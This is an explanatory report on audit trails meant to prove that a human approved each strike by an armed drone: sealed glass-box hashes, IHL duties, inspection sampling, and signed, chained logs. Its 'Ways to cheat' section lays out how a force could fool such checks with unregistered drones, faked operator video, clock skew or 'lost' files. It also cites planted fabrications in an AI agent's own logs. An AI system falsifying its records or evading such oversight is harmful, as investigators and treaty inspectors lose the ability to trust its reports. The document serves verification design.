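# Logging and audit trails to verify human approval of individual strikes

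## What a strike-approval record is and who would use it

A strike-approval record is stored evidence of who approved an attack by an uncrewed weapon, when, under what authority and on what sensor data. It covers a single strike, or engagement, meaning one use of a weapon against a target. Proposals for such records usually accompany a human-confirmation rule, which requires a person to approve each strike on a human target before the weapon acts. Without a record, outsiders have to rely on the armed force's own statement that someone approved the strike.

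Armed forces already hold much of the data needed for a strike-approval record. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) reports that around 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, that their operators chose targets from video and other sensor data, and that the forces routinely recorded the attacks. Altmann, a German physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, wants to use those recordings to check whether a human approved each attack, because nobody can tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a human command before it fires. The difference may lie only in the software, and a state could load another version after inspectors left.

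### One strike from detection to impact

In a hypothetical case, a small armed drone circles above a farm track near a front line. Its operator is at a console 30 kilometres away, and her commander is in another room. At 14:29:40 the drone's software detects a man walking with a long object in his hands, draws a box around him and labels him "armed person, 84 per cent".

Both the raw camera feed and the image on the operator's screen are worth keeping, because they can differ a good deal. The link may have compressed the video, or an on-screen box may have covered the object in a man's hands. An investigator who later sees only the sharp raw file may blame the operator for missing something that was never visible on her screen. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) lists the data presented to the operator first among the record's contents, and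 adds a second video view that shows the console and the operator's hands on the controls.

The label is a machine recommendation, and a useful record would include its wording, its score and the version of the software that produced it. Militaries now use such software at every stage of targeting. Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, applies image recognition to drone video and satellite pictures to detect, classify and track objects. In some cases the output informs a decision that the operator still has to make, but Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that in others it may reduce the operator's role to confirming the output.

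At 14:31:15 the operator calls her commander, describes the man and asks for permission to attack. The amount of paperwork behind the commander's answer depends on how the man became a target. In Sari's account of NATO doctrine, a planned target first goes on a candidate list. Reviewers then check that it is a lawful military objective and that an attack would fit the rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when it may fire. After approval it joins a prioritised list, and the crew sent to attack must still confirm that the person they see is the approved target. A target that turns up unexpectedly, like the man on the track, goes through a shorter and less formal version of the same steps. A log of the final button press would therefore miss most of the decision behind a planned strike. In the farm track case, most of the decision happens in the call between the operator and her commander,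 so that call has to be recorded.

The commander agrees, and at 14:32:07 the operator presses the control that confirms the attack. The record would hold this command and codes for the two people accountable for it. Two seconds later the drone releases its munition and records the release in its own log. The munition takes 22 seconds to fall. Suppose that halfway through its fall, the man drops what he is carrying and raises his hands.

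Whether the record includes that moment depends on when recording stops. Gubrud and Altmann suggested that the primary record be a slice of data running up to and including the command to engage. Altmann's later version continues until shortly after the command and adds the weapon's own log of launches and shots. Neither version necessarily covers the impact or the minutes after it, which matter legally as much as the command does. In those minutes, the camera might show who was hit, whether he survived and whether a second munition followed.

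### The law behind the approval

A basic rule of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, is distinction. Articles 48, 51(2) and 52(2) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions require the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at military objectives. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) lists the people an attacker may not target: civilians, unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting; medical and religious personnel; and anyone hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, shipwreck or capture. The man on the track was probably a civilian if the long object was a hoe, and probably a lawful target at 14:32:07 if it was a rifle, though he may have stopped being one before the munition landed.

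Article 41 of the Protocol protects a person whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. Article 57(2)(b) adds a duty to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. So it matters whether the operator could see the raised hands and whether she could still steer the munition away. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation and guardian of this law, regards attacks on people as an especially hard case for autonomous weapons because a person's status can change rapidly before a strike. In a later working paper, the ICRC (2026) warned that such weapons would endanger wounded, sick and surrendering combatants, and might breach the ban on denying quarter (refusing to spare those who surrender).

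The approval falls mainly under the duty to take precautions. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and establishing which particular person or object is about to be attacked. In an approval record, sensor data covers the gathering of information well, and comparing the approved target with the person actually struck can settle the question of identity. But the legal characterisation is a mental judgement, recorded only if the commander says or writes why the person counts as a fighter.

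Lawyers disagree about when this duty ends if the weapon finds the target. The ICRC holds that commanders must assess, before activating the weapon, whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful. Sari replies that the duty concerns the person actually attacked, so nobody can fully meet it until the weapon has found that person. On the ICRC's reading, the most important record is the commander's assessment, at activation, of the area, time limits and kinds of target. Sari's reading calls for data up to the moment the weapon selects an individual. The dispute is less pressing when a human confirms each strike, provided that person actually looks at the individual targeted.

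The Geneva Conventions also require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, the most serious war crimes, and to bring them before their own courts or hand them to another state party. States must suppress all lesser violations too. The treaties do not specify how to investigate, and Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found that national practice varies greatly and gets little public oversight. The ICRC and the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights published the *Guidelines on investigating violations of IHL* in 2019 to help fill this gap. The 16 nonbinding guidelines came out of a five-year project. They start with collecting, documenting and retaining information about military operations, before any suspicion has arisen. Just Security, an online law and policy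 forum, describes the guideline on recording operations at the earliest possible time as one of the less expected results of the expert meetings.

### Who would use the record

Military lawyers have to consider strike-approval records both before and after a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to examine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law, and Boulanin, in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, notes that these reviews take significant technical and financial resources. The reviewing lawyer has no strikes to examine yet, so she needs to know what an operator would see, how often the software mistakes a civilian for a combatant, and whether the weapon can log its own behaviour. Bo and colleagues suggest that the review should also cover opacity, because users of a machine-learning system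 can see its inputs and outputs but not necessarily how it got from one to the other. Once the weapon is in service, a legal adviser needs records of many strikes to find out whether operators ever reject the machine's recommendations. The United Kingdom has argued that any fielded system should leave an "auditable trail of the decision makers", with their assessments of whether the system suited the particular operation.

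An investigator works backwards from one strike. The inquiry may be the routine assessment that some forces make after every use of force, a safety investigation into a technical fault, an administrative inquiry or a criminal case. Often nobody knows at the start which of these it will become, because the investigator first establishes what happened and then asks who, if anyone, is responsible. Telling an accident from a violation is hard, and depends on what the people involved knew or should have known. The approver's name and the time of approval are not enough to establish that. The image on the screen, the earlier intelligence, the call to the commander and the software's known faults are also relevant. Bo and colleagues report that critics of existing military inquiries object to missing or insufficient recordings and to a bias towards military over civilian sources. A better approval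 record would help with the missing recordings, but it could worsen the bias if investigators came to treat the force's own file as complete.

Foreign and international inspectors would ask for less and have a harder time getting it. In Altmann's scheme, an international body would check whether a human commanded the attack, requesting the data months later, when it no longer has military value. It would pick strikes at random or on suspicion, for instance where a force reacted faster than people could, or where a swarm split into more groups than its operators could have handled. It would not judge whether the person targeted was a civilian. Other outside bodies, such as the International Criminal Court or a United Nations commission of inquiry, would judge that, and they need nearly everything a national investigator needs. They depend on the state's willingness to share it, except when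 they act under a binding decision of the UN Security Council.

### Four questions about any record

What a strike-approval record can prove depends on whether it is authentic and complete, whether it shows a real human judgment, and whether anyone outside the chain of command can see it. A record can do well on one of these criteria and fail on the others.

An authentic file is the one that the equipment made at the time, without later changes. The basic tool for checking this is the hash, a short code computed from a file. The code changes if any bit of the file changes, and nobody can rebuild the file from it. A toy version shows the idea. Write the approval on the farm track as 14320721, for 14:32:07 and operator number 21. Multiply the first digit by 1, the second by 2 and so on, and add up the results:

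1×1 + 2×4 + 3×3 + 4×2 + 5×0 + 6×7 + 7×2 + 8×1 = 90

If someone later changes the approval time to 14:35:07, the sum becomes 102, and anyone who noted the 90 on the day can tell that the entry has changed. A careful forger could get past this simple sum by choosing 14:35:05, which also gives 90. Real hash functions, such as the widely used SHA-256, make it practically impossible to find a second file with the same code, and the code for an hour of video is no longer than the code for a line of text. The check works only if the forger cannot replace the stored code along with the file. Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose keeping the codes in a separate, openly documented device, the "glass box", and passing copies to an international body.

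A digital signature helps tie the entry to a person. It is a code that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If operator 21 signs the 90 with her key, she cannot easily deny that her key was used, but a colleague who borrowed it could have made the same signature. Gubrud and Altmann propose putting the identity codes of the operator and commander in physical keys, which the two must control at all times and without which the weapon would not work. They concede that even then it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command.

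A time stamp records an entry's date and time. In the example, the operator's command is stamped 14:32:07 and the release 14:32:09, which is the right order if the command caused the release. The reverse order would suggest that the weapon fired first or that a clock was wrong. If the same force controls both clocks, outsiders have to trust that force. They have more reason to trust the time if an independent body received the hash at, say, 14:40, because the entry must have existed by then. None of these tools can show whether the contents were true to begin with. If an entry mislabels a farmer, sealing it preserves the error, and footage faked before it was hashed will pass every later check.

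A seal protects only the records that were sealed, so it can't show that the records are complete. If a force makes 100 strikes and files 99 records, those 99 may not reveal that one is missing. They also may not reveal that part of a strike is missing, such as the 22 seconds of the munition's fall. To find gaps, an inspector needs other evidence to compare with the records, such as the weapon's own log of launches, counts of munitions issued and returned, damage on the ground, or witnesses.

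If operator 21 had pressed the control one second after the box appeared, the record would be authentic and would show a human command, but it would also suggest that she had hardly looked. Gubrud and Altmann set a demanding standard for human judgment. The commander must have enough information to tell combatants from noncombatants without relying on the machine's assessment, and must otherwise hold fire. West reads "appropriate care", the phrase in a US-led political declaration on military AI, as conscious, context-specific decisions that draw on training, knowledge of the system and the target, and the law. A record can show some of the conditions for such a decision, including the time available, the image quality, the questions asked and the option to refuse. Attention has to be inferred, and a long pause before the button press might have been careful thought or distraction.

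A state can give foreign inspectors a hash of a strike video at little risk, because nobody can recover the video from the hash. But to judge whether the operator had good reason to fire, the inspectors need the video itself, the intelligence behind the strike and perhaps the software's error rates, which could reveal how well the force can see and how it picks its targets. Bo and colleagues call it a "sensitive question" whether outside investigators should get the same digital logs as the military's own investigators.

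## The Gubrud–Altmann proposal: sealed strike records for treaty inspectors

In May 2013 Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton University, and Jürgen Altmann wrote a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. They wanted a treaty that banned weapons from selecting and attacking targets on their own but still allowed remotely operated weapons. The same drone can work either way. Gubrud and Altmann argued that once a drone can find, track and rank targets and needs only a "go" signal, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a switch in its software. They proposed looking for evidence, after an attack, that a person had ordered it, rather than trying to control the software.

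### Why inspecting the weapon is not enough

Older arms control treaties mostly limited things that inspectors could count, such as the military hardware defined in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, explains that this approach fails for autonomy because almost any weapon can acquire autonomous functions without looking any different. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, noted that a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator is presumably meant to act alone. However, a vehicle that has such a link may still be able to act without it.

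A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and mounting points under the wings. Altmann still considers such a ban the best option for verification, but he thinks it is too late for one because too many states own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

Inspectors would therefore have to examine the software, which armed forces would be very reluctant to show to foreigners. Even clear, well-documented code is hard to interpret, and a state with something to hide could scramble it. Altmann and Sauer pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that even if an inspector saw the code and understood it, the finding could be out of date within minutes. For these reasons the 2013 paper called it "virtually impossible" to verify in advance that a weapon has no autonomous mode. The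 US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, likewise judged arms control of AI weapons technically unverifiable for the time being, though Altmann notes that it also recommended looking for technical means of verification.

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, argues that inspectors would not have to read all of a drone's code. A drone has subsystems for tasks such as navigation, communication, targeting and firing, and he proposes to open only the ones that matter. The firing subsystem would be a "verification zone", whose code inspectors may read. The others could stay closed, and inspectors would assume that AI might be running in them. A short, simple program at the zone's border would pass on commands only from approved sources. If a fire command could reach the weapon from a closed zone, the drone would fail the inspection. To catch later changes,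 inspectors would keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new one at the next visit, or a device on the drone would periodically hash the code and broadcast the result.

Mittelsteadt offers these as ideas for engineers to examine, and he expects many current weapons are too interconnected to divide this way. If it worked, his method would limit what a drone can do by itself, which the 2013 scheme does not attempt. But on a remotely operated drone, the approved source of the fire command is the radio link, and an inspector cannot tell from the drone whether a person or a program is at the other end. That requires evidence from the console at the time of the attack.

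### From the console to the inspectors

The proposed treaty would require states to ensure that a human being selects the target and decides to engage each time one of their robotic weapons uses force. Gubrud and Altmann would build this requirement into the weapon's controls. The operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select the target, at least when the system offers several, and another to start the attack. The system might then prompt the operator to confirm. They also suggested that the treaty could forbid control through a brain–computer interface, which might let an operator approve an attack without any physical movement.

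For each strike, the state would keep a file recording the operator's view, her hands, the commands and the identity codes. Altmann calls the store for this file a "black box" because its contents stay under national control. A second black box would hold the weapon's log.

A glass box would sit next to each black box. Its hardware and software would be public, so the inspecting side could check that it works as described and the inspected side could check that it collects nothing else. When the operator gives the command to attack, the glass box at the console would store the time of the command and the hash of the strike file, which together form the use of force identifier. The glass box on the weapon would detect a missile launch or gunfire through its own sensor or a signal from the weapon, then store the time and a hash of the weapon's data. An independent sensor would be much harder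 to fool, because a state could program the weapon not to send the signal.

The console's glass box then sends the identifier to the glass box on the weapon over the weapon's normal radio link. If inspectors later find the identifier there, they know this weapon was in contact with this console at about the time of the attack. They also check that the command's time stamp is earlier than the shot's.

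Inspectors from the treaty implementing organisation (TIO), the international body that would run the system, would periodically copy the codes from both glass boxes and check that the boxes work and are properly installed. If the TIO wanted the codes more often, consoles could upload them to a national server, and the TIO could fetch them through a secure channel. The state would keep each strike file until the TIO requested it. Altmann expects requests to come some months after a strike, and probably not much more than a year. He rejects live monitoring, which could interfere with military action and help enemies obtain useful information. After receiving a file, the TIO would compute its hash and compare the result with the code it already held.

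Weapons that destroy themselves in the attack need a different arrangement, because the glass box would be destroyed too. In Altmann's version, such a weapon immediately sends its pre-attack data to the control station, which stores the data and computes both hashes. Inspectors then have no independent record from the weapon, because everything they receive has passed through equipment at one site. They also have no record of what happens after the last transmission. If the link drops a kilometre from the target and software steers the final dive, the file shows which target the operator chose but not which one the weapon hit.

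The ban would exempt guns and interceptors that protect a ship or a base against incoming missiles, because they have to react faster than people can. The 2013 paper would permit them to fire automatically under human supervision, though never at people, and would require records of their use too.

### One strike with invented times

Suppose that in the hypothetical strike on the farm track, the operator marks the man on her screen at 14:31:10, just before she calls her commander. Suppose also that the state's file runs from five seconds before she marks him until five seconds after the command to attack.

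| Time | Event | What the glass boxes store |
|---|---|---|
| 14:31:10 | The operator selects the man | Nothing yet |
| 14:32:07 | She presses the control that confirms the attack | Console box: time of the command |
| 14:32:09 | The drone releases its munition | Weapon box: time of release and hash of the drone's log |
| 14:32:12 | The 67-second strike file ends | Console box: hash of the file, say 7c41e9, joined to the time 14:32:07 |
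| 14:32:13 | The identifier reaches the drone | Weapon box: a copy of the identifier |

Suppose a strike takes place on 4 March. On 29 March, inspectors visit the base and copy the codes from both boxes. In November, the TIO asks for the file behind code 7c41e9. The state hands it over, and the TIO computes the file's hash and gets 7c41e9 again. In the recording, TIO staff see the operator's hands press the control at 14:32:07. If the drone had released its munition at 14:32:04, the weapon's box would show a shot three seconds before the command.

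The identifier reaches the drone four seconds after the release. If the enemy jams the link at 14:32:10, the identifier never arrives, and inspectors can't tell a compliant strike from one in which nobody was in contact with the drone. A treaty would need a rule for such cases, perhaps that the operator resend the identifier once the link is back and record the delay.

### How many records to check

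Gubrud and Altmann later widened the grounds for asking to see a file. In their 2013 paper, the TIO would ask only when there was enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack. Gubrud's 2014 post added a possible quota of routine random inspections. Altmann's 2024 article includes both random selection and challenges, which suit different kinds of cheating.

Suppose that 1 per cent of a force's records are false, in the sense that the weapon attacked alone and the force made up the evidence of a human command. A single randomly chosen check then has a 99 per cent chance of missing the fraud. The chance that 300 checks all miss it is

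0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

so the chance of finding at least one false record is about 95 per cent. The size of the force hardly matters. About 300 checks are enough whether it made 10,000 strikes or a million, which is useful for an organisation with a small staff.

The TIO needs more checks when false records are rarer. To keep a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, it needs roughly three divided by the share of records that are false, or about 3,000 checks if 1 record in 1,000 is false. With only 300 checks, that chance would fall to about 26 per cent. If the force cheated once in 10,000 strikes, 300 checks would have a 3 per cent chance of finding that strike. The TIO can therefore use random checks to detect frequent autonomous attacks, but it would probably miss a single decisive raid.

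The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every false record they check. If they recognise only half, 300 checks have about a 78 per cent chance of success, and the TIO needs about 600 to reach 95 per cent again.

A challenge starts from a suspicion about a particular attack, so it could catch a single violation if somebody outside the force noticed something suspicious. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, describes what outsiders could look for without the attacking state's help. Besides the reaction speeds and swarm sizes that Altmann would watch for, sensors might show large groups of drones changing their behaviour together in response to events. States might also intercept orders about the use of autonomous weapons, or examine crashed drones. Kallenborn admits that these signs are ambiguous, since hundreds of drones following preprogrammed routes may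 look like a swarm that makes its own decisions. But the signs need only raise a reasonable doubt to justify opening a sealed file, which could then show whether the state had broken the treaty.

### Ways to cheat

A state could keep some weapons off the TIO's register. These weapons would have no glass boxes and produce no identifiers, so checks on registered weapons would not detect them. Nuclear inspection once had the same gap. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, recounts that International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, especially before the 1990s, concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The weapon programmes behind those facilities were all discovered or ended before they produced a bomb.

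Gubrud and Altmann reply that militarily potent autonomous weapons need extensive development and testing, which a state would find hard to hide. Altmann also proposes exchanges of information about each type of drone, inspections of bases, observers at manoeuvres, and searches of the internet and witness accounts. This answer is fair for large drones and sophisticated swarms but much weaker for small, simple weapons. Kallenborn points out that these take only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built paintball guns that find and shoot at targets by themselves. He also reports that Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones. Altmann calls the extra cost of his scheme negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons, but this is more plausible for an aircraft that flies for years than for a small drone that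 flies once. Registration would still make some violations easy to prove. If the enemy shot down an armed drone and found no glass box in the wreck, the state that used it would have broken the rules whether or not the drone was autonomous.

A state could also fake the operator's approval. The console's glass box hashes whatever data it receives and cannot distinguish a press of the control from a command that a program has inserted. The film of the operator's hands is meant to reveal such commands, but a force could feed old or synthetic film into the camera's input. It would have to prepare the film before the attack, since the hash is fixed within seconds. The identity keys would tie a named person to the fraud, and that person might reveal it.

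Inspectors could find some of these frauds from the identifiers alone. If an operator needs at least 40 seconds to look at a target and decide, one console can produce at most 90 identifiers in an hour, so inspectors would have reason to challenge a console that produced 300. A state could respond by spreading the identifiers over more consoles, or by hiring people to press the control whenever a box appears on the screen. In the second case, a human would give every command and the hashes and time stamps would be valid, but the attacks would lack the independent judgment that Gubrud and Altmann demand of the commander. The scheme also tracks only what passes through the console. Sauer quotes the view that parts of an autonomous weapon system can be intangible and spread over several places, which makes it unclear where the system begins and ends. If a program on a distant server chose the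 target, the strike file would show that choice only as a mark on the operator's screen.

The order of the time stamps is only as reliable as the clocks. Suppose again that the drone fires by itself at 14:32:04 and the operator presses the control at 14:32:07. If the console's clock is five seconds slow, it stamps her command 14:32:02, and the command appears to precede the shot. Inspectors can compare the clocks with a reference during their visits, but a dishonest state could correct the error before they arrive. One remedy would be to send a code to the weapon before it can fire, so that the weapon's glass box records the code's arrival and the shot on the same clock. The 2013 version of the strike file would allow this because it ends with the command to engage, so the console could compute the hash at once. Altmann's later version runs on for a moment after the command, so its hash comes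 too late in the example. It would therefore give weaker proof of the order of events, though it records more of what happened.

Finally, a state could refuse to hand over a file or claim to have lost it. The TIO would at least know that the file had existed, because it holds the hash. Equipment breaks in war, so the treaty might reasonably tolerate the loss of 5 files in 100. But a force with 1 false record in 100 could then claim to have lost every false record the TIO requested, and 300 random checks would find nothing. The rules would therefore have to count a missing file as a failed check, at least when the losses involved suspicious strikes.

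Even then, nobody can force a state to cooperate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* discusses devices that would check what AI chips are doing, and considers adapting them to drones. It acknowledges that a state could stop the verification and break its commitments at any moment, but argues that the arrangement could still be stable if both sides want verification and can respond in kind when the other drops out. Gubrud and Altmann also rely on self-interest, because a state that opens its files can refute false accusations and encourage others to comply. For serious suspicions, they list private talks, formal consultations, the UN Security Council and, as a last resort, withdrawal from the treaty.

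A treaty's purpose determines how much cheating it can tolerate. Mittelsteadt cites the standard of Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who wanted verification to reveal any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side its benefit. Files that arrive months after a strike would rarely meet that standard in a war. Gubrud argues more modestly that the risk of exposure would be enough to deter states from using fully autonomous weapons. In their 2013 paper, Gubrud and Altmann consider their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at nonstrategic military targets, but say that weapons of strategic concern may need stronger ones.

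### Testing and political acceptance

Gubrud and Altmann called their 2013 design a "conceptual sketch". Eleven years later Altmann described no prototype. He wrote that researchers could develop glass boxes, algorithms and the links to the TIO and test them in simulations. He added that the rules for weapons that destroy themselves and the possible inclusion of automatic close-in defences still needed work, and he called for a systematic study of cheating and countermeasures. Altmann and Sauer suggested in 2017 that a blockchain, a shared database that resists later changes, might improve the glass box. A blockchain would protect codes already in the database, but it would not help against an unregistered drone or a faked operator.

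The recordings already exist, and software for computing hashes is widely used. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads (2025)* traces the idea of sealing a military secret and opening it later back at least to 1990, when the physicist Richard Garwin proposed sealed declarations of where NATO and Soviet conventional forces stood in Europe. But nobody knows how the whole system would behave in a war, with jammed links, destroyed consoles and crews under fire. Altmann looks to nuclear disarmament as a model for hardware trials, since the United Kingdom and Norway, among others, have worked together on inspection methods. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification has been developing inspection procedures for over a decade and has tried them out in notional exercises. A similar exercise for drones could use an invented conflict and a team with orders to cheat.

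Altmann sees political will as the main obstacle. Gubrud and Altmann assumed in 2013 that states would accept on-site inspections and monitoring devices if these revealed only strictly limited information and did not cost too much. Recent history gives little support to that assumption. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. No autonomous weapons treaty exists yet, and in August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) was still urging governments to agree that November to start negotiating one.

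Altmann recalls that governments have sometimes claimed that a treaty was unverifiable to avoid arguing openly against arms control. He and Gubrud also point out that states regularly respect several weapons bans that have no compliance measures, such as those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But a blinding laser is a distinct kind of weapon, and an army that has given it up can't get it back by changing a setting, whereas a remotely operated weapon might be made autonomous that way.

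Altmann suggests that, as a first step that needs no treaty, states could deposit their hashes with a trusted intermediary, which would confirm on request that a recording is genuine. Two hostile neighbours could do this voluntarily to protect themselves against the charge of having edited a video after the event. But without inspectors to examine the glass boxes and the register, other states would learn little about strikes for which a state deposited nothing.

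### What inspectors and spies would learn

Gubrud and Altmann wrote that anyone who broke into the TIO's database would find no useful intelligence, only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hash of a video, but the hash of a short log entry is easier to attack. An enemy who knows the format could hash every plausible entry, such as each second of the day combined with each type of munition, and see which one matches. The standard remedy is to add a long random number to the entry before hashing it and to keep that number secret until the file is opened.

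The time stamps are a bigger problem, since the TIO has to be able to read them. Suppose that six consoles at one base produce about 12 identifiers a day for a month, then 60 between four and five o'clock one morning, then none for a week. An enemy with this list could infer when the force launches large attacks, how many crews it has on duty and perhaps when it runs short of munitions. Gubrud's post raises the possibility of recording each strike's location as well as its time. That would help inspectors match a file to a crater, but anyone who stole the records could also see where the force had struck.

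Holding the hash codes back for a few weeks would make a leak less harmful, but it would also weaken the evidence, because the state would have more time to invent a strike file and rig the boxes to match before an outside body had the codes. More frequent remote downloads of the codes, which Altmann allows for, would strengthen the evidence but reveal more about the pace of operations. This is a small example of a wider problem in AI arms control. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and efforts to limit the exposure leave uncertainty.

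Opening a file reveals still more, even a year later. The 2013 paper says that a state could reveal selected details of a strike, perhaps handing over the full record in encrypted form, but it does not explain how. In the published design, one hash covers the entire file. If the state blurred the map in the corner of the screen or removed the commander's voice, the hash would no longer match, and the TIO could not tell whether the edit was harmless or dishonest. To show the operator's hands and keep the rest secret, the state would have to seal the file in separate pieces from the start or use a more elaborate kind of proof.

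## Signed, chained logs and proofs drawn from secret records

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme hashes each strike file separately, without linking it to the others. Engineers who build sensitive logs usually link the entries, so that changing one also changes the hashes of all later entries. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording the work of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), traces the practice to Haber and Stornetta, two cryptographers who linked hashes to prove when documents existed. Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that websites use to identify themselves, now applies related methods across the internet.

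### Chains, signatures and outside copies

Suppose the log of the farm track strike has four entries. The operator selects the man at 14:31:10, the commander gives permission at 14:31:50, the operator orders the attack at 14:32:07 and the drone releases its munition at 14:32:09. The logging software hashes the selection entry and copies the hash into the permission entry. It then hashes the permission entry, including the copied hash, puts the result into the attack order entry, and continues this way to form a hash chain. If someone later changes the permission time to 14:30:50, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Deleting an entry or swapping two breaks the chain in the same way.

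Anyone with full control of the log can repair the break, though. They recompute the altered entry's hash, put it in the next entry and repeat this for every later entry, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. They can also delete entries from the end without breaking the chain, because no remaining entry depends on them.

Personal signatures make the repair harder. If the commander signs her permission with her own key, a forger who changes the entry also needs that key. Her signature must cover the details of the attack, or someone could attach a genuine approval to the wrong target. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents and recommends a signature or token tied to the specific action, because a name typed into a field proves little. On the farm track, the commander would sign a file that identifies the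 marked man, the drone, the munition and the time her permission expires.

Signatures do not solve the problem of borrowed keys. If the commander leaves her key card in the console for the night crew, every strike that night carries her signature. Malicious software could also show her one target and have her sign for another. If her card is stolen, the force can cancel the key once she reports it, but nobody can tell which signatures made in the meantime were hers. And because the state issues the keys, it can issue one to an officer who does not exist. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on evidence about AI decisions, points out that signatures are meaningful in practice only if others can check who holds the keys and monitor the system that certifies them. For strikes, inspectors might hold a sealed list of key holders and check parts of it against real officers during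 visits.

The owner of a log can rewrite it undetected unless somebody else holds a copy of a later hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the hashes of every 100 entries into one summary hash and give it to an outside party, together with a pointer to the previous summary. Rewriting the log produces a summary that doesn't match the outside copy. In their tests on artificial workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different people different versions of the log, with no false alarms. Each entry took about 48 microseconds longer to log and used 512 extra bytes. Storing the summaries of 100,000 entries on a public blockchain cost $2.30, which would cover 25,000 strikes at four entries per strike.

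The shorter the interval between summaries, the more the outside copy limits backdating. If the console sends a summary every ten minutes, a commander who sees the wreckage at 14:45 can no longer add an approval stamped 14:31, because the 14:40 summary does not include it. She could still have added it at 14:35, before that summary was sent.

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that, even with very short intervals, an intruder who takes over the logging machine controls everything it writes from then on. An older method by Schneier and Kelsey protects the earlier entries. The machine changes its secret key after every entry and erases the old one, so an intruder who takes over at 15:00 cannot forge an entry from 14:31. But the method does little to stop the machine's owner, treaty inspectors' main suspect, from forging entries if the owner kept a copy of the starting key.

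Sending a summary after every 100 entries would reveal the pace of operations, as the time stamps in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme do. A force could instead send one every ten minutes, whether or not it had made any strikes, so its summaries would look the same during an offensive as during a lull. Inspectors would then need the state to tell them how many strikes each summary covered before they could draw a random sample.

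The outside party could be a treaty organisation, a commercial time-stamping service or a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain when the two sides have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust, so it would add little under a treaty that already provides an inspecting body. None of these options keeps the strike file itself available. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a lodged hash supports a proof that a file existed and has not changed, but identity and authorisation need separate controls.

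### False entries from the start

Every tool described so far protects what the software wrote, whether or not it was true. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in logs that an AI agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over the log flagged none of them, while a second log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

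A proposal for military use has the same weakness. *Building a Cryptographic Flight Recorder for Military AI* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a standard for logging AI strike recommendations and commanders' decisions. Kamimura founded VeritasChain, which promotes its own logging standards, and calls the military version a conceptual draft. The signed record would include the length of the commander's review. In the sample program, a commander takes 70 seconds to reject a strike near a school, but the program doesn't measure that time. It adds 70 seconds to the review's start time and writes the entry immediately, so the entry is time-stamped more than a minute before the recorded end of the review. The chain check still finds no errors because it compares only the hashes and the order of the entries.

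When a commander approves a strike, the sample code also records by default that they have reviewed the estimate of civilian harm. The code is only a demonstration, and a finished product could measure both things properly. Someone would still have to check that it did, because a signed entry looks the same whether its value was observed or filled in by default.

### Matching releases to approvals

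A missing entry leaves an investigator nothing to examine, unlike a false one. A completeness rule addresses missing approvals by requiring every weapon release to match exactly one signed approval. The approval must name the same weapon and target, the commander must have signed it before the release, and it must not have expired.

Suppose that in one night a force's weapons record 40 releases and its commanders sign 41 approvals. An inspector who pairs releases with approvals can find problems that these totals don't show. Here, 37 releases each have their own approval, two share one, and one has none. The three unused approvals are not a problem if the crews called off those attacks. The shared approval breaks the rule unless the treaty lets one approval cover a stated number of munitions. The release without an approval is either an unauthorised attack or a gap in the records.

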